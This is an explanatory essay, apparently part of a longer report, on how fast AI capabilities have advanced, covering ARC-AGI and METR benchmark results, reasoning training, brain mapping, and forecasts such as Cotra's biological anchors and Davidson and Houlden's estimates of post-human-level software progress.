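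Scale has contributed to every recent case in the table. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, or roughly a millionfold in total. The computation needed to reach a fixed score also fell by about two-thirds each year, mostly through many small improvements to the algorithms, which amounts to a reduction by a factor of nearly 60,000 over ten years.

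### Training models to reason in steps

When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published their test of competition mathematics in 2021, they warned that larger models alone would be an impractical way to solve it. A large part of the eventual solution was to reward models for correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in January 2025. Its model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each solution more or less likely according to

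(its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training therefore reinforces right solutions more strongly when they are rarer. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, this training raised its score on a hard school contest from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its solutions grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

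Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether the method creates new ability. When they gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, the models without this training eventually solved at least as many problems as those with it. Reinforcement may therefore have mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. That is still a large practical gain, since users can rarely pick the one right answer out of hundreds.

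### Three generations of abstract puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system solves problems it has not met before. In the first two, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained people, but up to ten attempted each one, so a typical person might not solve them all.

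GPT-3 scored zero on the ARC-AGI-1 test in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger effort, scored only 5 per cent in 2024. That year, Chollet said that large language models were a dead end on the way to AGI and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason in steps, scored 87.5 per cent. It scored only about 3 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, but by 17 November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 per cent on that test, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs both. These newer systems are still language models, so the dead end was at least much further away than Chollet thought, though he could fairly reply that they work through a problem before answering, which the models he was criticising did not do.

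ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve all 135 games, while the best model scored 0.37 per cent, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

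The human standard at launch was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as the standard gets only 25 per cent for that level.

Scores on the test rose slowly, then very fast. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto notes that one model scored 0.43 per cent, another 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent in July. He wrote that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating it in September.

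GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on what the model may keep between moves. Under ARC Prize's Standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. Under the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software summarises the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7 per cent with the Standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter.

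OpenAI had already demonstrated the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Its overall score on the benchmark rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted such settings if they are available to every customer and contain no knowledge of the test.

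The adapter's score seems better for comparing Astra with people, who also remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize does not say which set-up produced the 100 per cent it lists for GPT-6.2 in November, but its entry for GPT-6 matches the adapter run.

### What a high score leaves out

Companies can prepare for a test once they know its format. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored 30.2 per cent on it in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only matched two models that it had beaten easily, or would have been expected to beat, on public tests. When a game combined rules in a less familiar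 way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

Success on one ARC test doesn't guarantee success on the next, either. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored nearly the same on ARC-AGI-2, at 81.7 and 83.9 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 2.55 and 72.44 per cent. Part of that difference may come from the set-up, but no one could have predicted it from the ARC-AGI-2 scores alone.

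ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users of GPT-6.2 complained of strange questions in the middle of long tasks, answers that were hard to interpret and steps repeated in loops. The model also did no better than GPT-6 on an independent index of coding ability. User complaints are weak evidence of how often faults occur, but the coding result shows that a model can score perfectly on new games without getting better at ordinary work.

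### How long a task models can finish

METR tries to measure something closer to work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks that took from a few seconds to many hours, mostly in software. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, h was about an hour and β about 1. On this curve, its chance of success is 80 per cent on a 15-minute task and 20 per cent on a four-hour one.

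METR estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had one of 16 hours or more. The horizon therefore doubled at least eight times in three years, or at least once every four and a half months on average. METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long.

A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a model can do any two-day job. The 50 per cent standard is too low for most employers. The people METR timed were also new to the projects, and a regular member of staff could be several times faster. The most important limit is that a program scores most of the tasks. In August 2025, METR examined 18 tasks from real software projects more closely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was ready to use, because of problems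 such as missing documentation or poor quality. Horizons are therefore good evidence that models have improved very quickly at work that can be checked automatically, but weaker evidence about other work.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into programs helped at first, but that general methods able to use more computation later overtook those programs by a wide margin. He said this had happened repeatedly in 70 years of AI research, and gave chess, Go, speech and vision as examples. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computers get faster.

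The photographs are the strongest evidence for his view, even though the breakthrough came from a brain-inspired design. The designers of convolutional networks built in the assumption that a detector useful in one part of a picture is useful everywhere. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers, which have much less of this assumption built in, on the same task. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. The built-in assumption had made up for a shortage of data, and it was no longer an advantage once there was enough.

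Chess is a less clear example. Deep Blue relied on enormous amounts of search, but its designers also gave it thousands of hand-chosen features for judging a position, and grandmasters prepared its openings. A program that learned everything from self-play came 20 years later.

A recent experiment tests the lesson on abstract puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver they built without a neural network. Hand-written pattern detectors guide its search for the shortest program that explains the example grids. It solved 13.3 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

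GPT-6.2's score of 95.8 per cent is far higher, as Sutton would predict, but hand-built knowledge is still useful when money or computing power is short. The solver, combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, scored 31.5 per cent on the contest's hardware.

As a claim about history, the lesson holds up well for the highest score anyone eventually reaches. It is a weaker guide to how soon that happens. Ideas are still necessary, since backpropagation and rewards for correct answers were ideas about how to use computation. The lesson also depends on the learner having enough data or a reliable way to check its attempts.

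Outside tools are general when the model makes new ones for each game, but not when people design them for a particular game. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 milestone prize to Tufa Labs for a small language model that plays ARC-AGI-3 by writing and running Python. When Astra could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. Claude Opus 4.6, with hand-made software around it, scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

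### Learning after training

Most models still stop learning when training ends. Continual learning is difficult because the weights that store an old skill are the same ones that a new skill changes. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind borrowed an idea from the brain, where some synapses seem to become harder to change after learning. Their method minimises

error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

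Here θᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. Moving a weight with an F of 10 adds 100 times the penalty of moving one with an F of 0.1 by the same amount. With this penalty, one network could learn several Atari games in turn, though not as well as a separate network for each.

Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in 2024 that as a network learned to distinguish one pair of image categories after another, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented the decline.

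Developers usually leave a language model's weights unchanged and let it keep notes, as in the ARC-AGI-3 set-ups. This works until the notes become too long to use well. A more ambitious approach changes only the few weights that matter most for a new fact. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts. Its score on general questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training and by 11 per cent when they updated only a small, selected part of its memory. The method greatly reduced one kind of forgetting, but learning isolated facts is much easier than learning a job over several months.

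### Learning from few examples

ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much experience a model needs, since every action is an experiment. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. The result counts against the view that machines always need more experience than people to learn something new.

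But Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of other material. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde instead trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles and 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's. So the leading approach is to train on a great deal of data first and adapt quickly afterwards. This works very well for short puzzles and games, but learning from little data from the start remains unsolved.

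### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that animals have relied on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so selection has refined these skills until they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is so recent that people do it badly, which makes it easier for machines to match.

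Later developments only partly support his view. Machines learned to name objects in photographs long before they could do research mathematics, although seeing is a much older skill. The availability of data and of quick, automatic checks seems to explain this order better than the age of the skills does. The internet provided billions of pictures, and a program can check an answer in mathematics, but there is no similar collection of data on the forces in a hand as it ties a shoelace.

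Robots do well at tasks they can practise in a simulator. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing drone mostly in simulation, and it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Cloth and food are harder to simulate than air, so the leading approach to household work starts with a model trained on pictures and text, then trains it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and finally lets the robot practise. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in November 2025 that this practice more than doubled its robots' speed on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved their failures.

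General skill is much further off. In a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning entry earned about 26 per cent of the available credit. Pothos and Widdows count the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness among the main remaining limits of chatbots. But a body alone would not be enough, since the robots in these experiments have bodies and still struggle.

This pattern is also a reason for caution about the table of past successes. Engineers closed the gaps where they had plentiful data or an easy way to test success. The remaining gaps may lack both, so the speed of past progress may be a poor guide to how long they will last.

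### Copying a brain

Engineers could in principle copy a brain instead of finding new methods. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), they would have to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the images into a model of every cell and connection, and run the model on a powerful enough computer with a real or simulated body. None of the successes in the table came this way.

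Brain scanning has advanced a great deal. In October 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells through thousands of thin slices, and people spent about 33 years of working time correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million years of work, so better software is essential.

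In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse was alive and watching videos. The images take up about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so similar images of it would need

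1.2 × 10⁶ × 1.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²¹ bytes

or about 2 billion one-terabyte drives.

Researchers have already used the fly map to build useful simulations. In one, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same simple firing rule and assumed that more synapses meant a stronger connection. When they activated the cells that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But it could not learn and covered only a few behaviours.

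A wiring map shows where a brain's synapses are, but not exactly how strong they are, how they change with experience or how each cell responds to its inputs. It also leaves out the many chemical signals that travel between cells not connected by a synapse. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and measured how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because of these signals. These omissions help explain why the worm's wiring map did not quickly lead to a lifelike simulation.

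Recordings can supply some of the missing information. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed that simulated networks with identical wiring can behave very differently if their cells have different properties. Even when those properties were unknown, recording a small share of the neurons was often enough to predict the activity of the rest. If this holds for real brains, researchers will not have to measure every cell. They will still have to record a living brain and then map the same brain after death, as the MICrONS team did for a cubic millimetre of tissue.

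## How forecasts use the human brain as a yardstick

Engineers can use the human brain to estimate how much computation human abilities require, even if they never copy it. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ in 2008, but nobody had a program that could make one think like a person. Moravec had estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one.

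### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when a company could afford it. TAI is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation using several comparisons from biology, which she called anchors.

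The simplest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that the average one had about as much computing power as a nematode worm. If such a worm does 10⁴ FLOP per second and the process took 600 million years, or 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

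10²¹ × 10⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP

This counts only the animals' neurons. An engineer who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the world they lived in.

The other anchors start from the brain's speed and ask how much training a network of similar power would need:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

A "lesson" is the experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. This is immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra assumed that each second of experience would take 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the network needs 3 × 10¹⁴ lessons of 30 seconds each, training takes about 10³² FLOP. She was more uncertain about the length of a lesson than about anything else in the calculation.

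Epoch AI summarises her central estimates and the weight she gave each. The last two columns below add a simple calculation of when training would reach each anchor. It starts from the 3 × 10²³ FLOP OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes steady growth in effective computation, which counts both larger training runs and more efficient algorithms.

| Anchor | FLOP | Weight | Year at 3.6× a year | Year at 10.7× a year |
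|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 | 2024 |
| Brain-sized network, short lessons | 10³² | 15% | 2035 | 2028 |
| As many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 2037 | 2029 |
| Brain-sized network, medium lessons | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2040 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long lessons | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2051 | 2037 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Her assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, but she expected spending and chip prices to level off, so her own dates were later than those in the table. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052.

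The choice of anchor depends partly on what human intelligence is like. If people learn nearly everything by one general method, the lifetime anchor deserves to be taken seriously, because a machine with an equally good method would need little more computation than a brain performs while growing up. If the mind instead consists of many specialised parts, the estimate should also include the computation needed to find them. That could be far less than the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ operations, since engineers may search much more efficiently than evolution did.

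### What happened when training passed a human lifetime

Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, more than the simple estimate for a lifetime. By the rule of thumb for training, the largest Llama 3 model used

6 × 405 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or 36 lifetimes. Neither model was AGI. So a human lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods that engineers had.

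Cotra had expected this. She thought 10²⁴ was far too low, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because it implied that existing systems should already have been close to transformative. She therefore raised the estimate to 10²⁸ and still gave it a weight of only 5 per cent. If the faster growth rate in the table is right, effective computation passed even this adjusted figure in about 2024.

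The result suggests that people have much better training efficiency than language models, as well as better sample efficiency. The difference in training efficiency depends on how fast the brain computes. If it does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than Llama 3 used. But if the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year since Llama 3, they should now be near 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a lifetime on any estimate in Carlsmith's range.

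The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation evolution used to produce what a child is born with, which may explain part of the difference. But it shows that some physical system can reach human ability with about 10²⁴ FLOP of further learning. The anchor failed as a way to predict a date, but it is still a reason to think engineers could make training far more efficient.

### Why Cotra's dates were too late

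In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky objected that brains and machines use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from a figure for the other. He pointed out that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. FLOP are a better guide than watts, since models improve predictably with more training computation. But Yudkowsky is right that we don't know how much machine computation is equivalent to the brain's, and the amount changes whenever someone finds a better algorithm.

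He also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete before the date it predicted. He reluctantly offered an anchor of his own. According to *Bio Anchors*, a guide to Scott Alexander's posts, he put it somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a childhood, in which a capable mind learns as much as it can from experience. The two are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so his anchor hardly narrows the range.

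In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that no completely new method has arrived and that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed, but much faster. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Epoch AI later put the improvement at a factor of three a year. Over six years, Cotra's rate gives a factor of about 5, while Epoch AI's gives 729.

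Cotra based her figure mainly on a study showing that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network fell 44-fold in seven years. She then lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative system. But researchers later found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more of the easy improvements remain. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

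In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, and its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The choice of anchor mattered much less. Alexander reports that keeping only the brain-sized network with medium lessons barely changes Cotra's original estimates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. So the forecast's main error was about how fast engineers improve algorithms, and had little to do with the brain.

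Cotra revised her views before most of this was known. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median forecast to about 2040. She had seen little evidence that machines were approaching human sample efficiency, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. A model that could automate most AI research might be enough, and it could learn much of that work from short training tasks. Its research might then produce more efficient learners.

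In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In March, METR, where she now works, measured a horizon of at least 16 hours.

Some forecasters have since replaced the brain with a different yardstick. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation an "automated coder" would require. Time horizons measure what machines can do, mostly in software, so forecasters who use them don't have to convert between brains and computers. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the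 project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August.

### How far software could go beyond human learning

The brain is still useful for estimating how much better AI could become after it matches people. Davidson and Houlden start with AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training this AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. To allow for uncertainty, they estimate that its training would be 100 to 1 million times less efficient than a person's.

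They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible, and list seven ways to do better. The gains multiply, so we can add their orders of magnitude. A factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude.

| Source of improvement | Gain | Orders of magnitude | Why people fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Lives are too short |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Experts spend most of their time on other things |
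| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Lessons are often poor |
| Freedom from physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Signals are slow and synapses adjust locally |
| The best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Nobody has all the favourable genes |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Evolution missed better algorithms |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Language is slow and imprecise |
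| **Total** | | **4 to 14** | |

Davidson and Houlden lowered the top from 14 to 10, without calculating the size of the cut, because they thought 14 was extremely high and that they might have counted some gains twice. For example, a good machine learning course leaves out unrelated material such as poetry and explains the subject well, so it could count as both more relevant data and better data. Similarly, a gene that helps someone learn may do so by improving the brain's learning rules.

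Adding the gap between the first such AI and a person gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective training computation has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. Either figure would be far larger than any gain researchers have achieved so far. The largest they cite is a hundredfold improvement in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

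### The brain's supposed shortage of data

The largest item in the table comes from studies showing that language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens per weight. If a synapse is like a weight, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses should have 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. Davidson and Houlden count one piece per second, so a person gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years and would need more than 60 million years to collect the rest. A smaller network with more data could supposedly perform as well with much less computation. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Davidson and Houlden that it would need 4.5 orders of magnitude less.

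We can roughly reproduce this with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models. It predicts that a network with 10¹⁴ weights trained on 10⁹ tokens would have the same error as one with about 250 million weights trained on 8 billion tokens, which takes around 50,000 times less computation to train. Llama 3 has more than 1,000 times as many weights as this smaller network and was trained on more than 1,000 times as many tokens. If the formula applied to brains, Llama 3 would have been far beyond human ability in 2024.

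One problem is that a second of human experience may contain much more than one token does. If we count each second as 1,000 tokens, the saving in the same formula falls from about 50,000 to 200. The formula also describes only one kind of network, trained on unsorted internet text. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update, who argues much as Cannell does, points out that people learn from a carefully ordered curriculum. The commenter adds that a small network trained for longer may match a large one on old material but will still learn more slowly from anything new. On this view, a large brain with little data is a good design for a learner that has to adapt quickly.

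### How much depends on the brain being a kludge

Of the seven items, only the one for better learning rules clearly assumes that the brain is a kludge. Davidson and Houlden compare the brain with a giraffe, which has a nerve that runs down its neck and back up to end close to where it began. The item for human variation partly assumes a kludge too, although some of that variation may come from harmful mutations in a good design. The item for physical constraints fits a brain that is optimal under its constraints, since a computer, unlike a brain, can use the same weight in many places at once. The other four are about how long people live, what they study and how they communicate.

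Suppose a reader believes that the brain's algorithm is nearly the best possible for living tissue. Removing the items for learning rules and human variation leaves

3 to 11.5 orders of magnitude

Lowering the top of the range in the same proportion as Davidson and Houlden did gives about 3 to 8, compared with their 4 to 10. Someone who thinks the algorithm would also be nearly optimal on a computer should remove the item for physical constraints too, which leaves about 2.5 to 7. If the other figures are right, even a reader who completely rejects the kludge view should expect a lot of room for improvement on human learning.

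The shortage of data matters more. If the reader who kept physical constraints also drops the data shortage, the range before any cut is only 2 to 6.5.

These totals depend on the individual figures, and the evidence for most of them is thin. Davidson has explained that he interviewed people about how learning could improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. One critic asked why better learning rules should be worth a factor of 3 to 30, when 300 or 3 million seemed just as possible. Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was wider than his range. The paper now includes a warning that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and that some gains could exceed its upper figures. The list helps show where improvements might come from, but 4 to 10 is best read as a summary of informed guesses.

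### Whether improvements get too hard to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that even if there is a lot of room for improvement, progress could take a very long time because ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

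Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. In their model,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1))

Each doubling takes about 12 per cent less time than the one before if r is 2.5, and about 15 per cent more if r is 0.6.

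In Thorstad's example, chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which makes r about 5. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, as long as it also supplies enough new researchers. To rule out acceleration, Thorstad would need to show that r is below 1 for AI software.

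Davidson and Houlden begin with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition, then raise it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable. They then lower it to 1.2, for reasons such as a fixed supply of computers and the loss of the easiest improvements. Most of these adjustments are judgements, and their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 40 per cent chance that progress slows from the start. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical and doubt that an explosion in AI progress would last for more than one order of magnitude of improvement.

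Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it, an objection that a high r does not answer. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points. If that is true in general, increasing resources by ten orders of magnitude would bring ten similar steps, not an AI ten billion times as intelligent. Davidson and Houlden can accept this, since they measure progress by what effective computation has achieved in recent years. Three years of such progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and three more separated ChatGPT from o3. But Davidson and Houlden have to assume that the steps remain as useful far above the human level, where nobody has any measurements.

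### When AI arrives and what happens afterwards

Davidson and Houlden put the chance that AI packs at least three years of progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20 per cent. Both estimates assume that companies don't pause to check the systems or wait for people to understand them. When such AI will first exist is a separate forecast, and views about human intelligence affect the two forecasts differently.

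Cannell thinks the brain's learning is efficient but general, and that engineers already have something similar in transformers. This favours an early date for human-level AI, since no unknown principle has to be discovered first. If the brain is already near the practical limit of training efficiency, most of the remaining gain from software is the two to six orders of magnitude needed to catch up with it, which limits progress after that point. The commenter who shares his outlook expects growth to come mainly from more minds and a richer shared culture, and therefore to accelerate more gently, with the most dramatic change around 2047.

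Byrnes expects the opposite pattern. If human-like AI requires an idea that nobody has found, we can't predict when someone will find it from larger training runs or longer time horizons. But computers would already be plentiful by then. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results with such a method to superintelligence. This could happen quickly because 100 of the Nvidia servers described earlier, running at peak speed, could do the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. In his view, human-like AI could therefore arrive later than Cannell expects and bring a much more sudden change.

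Bostrom's threshold argument has almost no bearing on the date, since people could be barely intelligent enough for civilisation and still be very hard to imitate. It matters more for what comes next, because it suggests that the human level is not a natural place for progress to stop. In *Superintelligence*, he describes the speed of improvement as

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

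and considers a transition of days or weeks plausible. But the threshold argument gives no value for the difficulty. Davidson and Houlden think that progress could easily be three times as fast as in recent years, averaged over a year, and might be ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major new method, which is the case that Byrnes has in mind.

A reader's view on whether the brain is a kludge affects the early speed of progress less than we might expect. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1, and progress begins to slow, after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit. With their middle distance of 11 orders of magnitude, that happens after about 1.8 orders of magnitude. For a reader who thinks the brain's algorithm is nearly the best possible for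 living tissue, the middle distance is about 9.5, and the slowdown begins after about 1.6. The difference is larger if r starts high, because software then covers much more of the distance before progress slows.

Recent evidence is more useful for estimating the speed than the limit. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If half of all progress normally comes from software and the other half did not change, software progress was about 2.8 times as fast. That is already within the range of 2 to 32 that Davidson and Houlden allow for full automation, although people still supervise the work. The early gains may also use up some of the easiest improvements, leaving less for fully automated research to find.

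*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that most current estimates for AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later estimates come mainly from people who expect the current approach to fail. Someone who agrees with Byrnes about language models has a reason to expect a later date, even though Byrnes expects the change to be faster once it begins.
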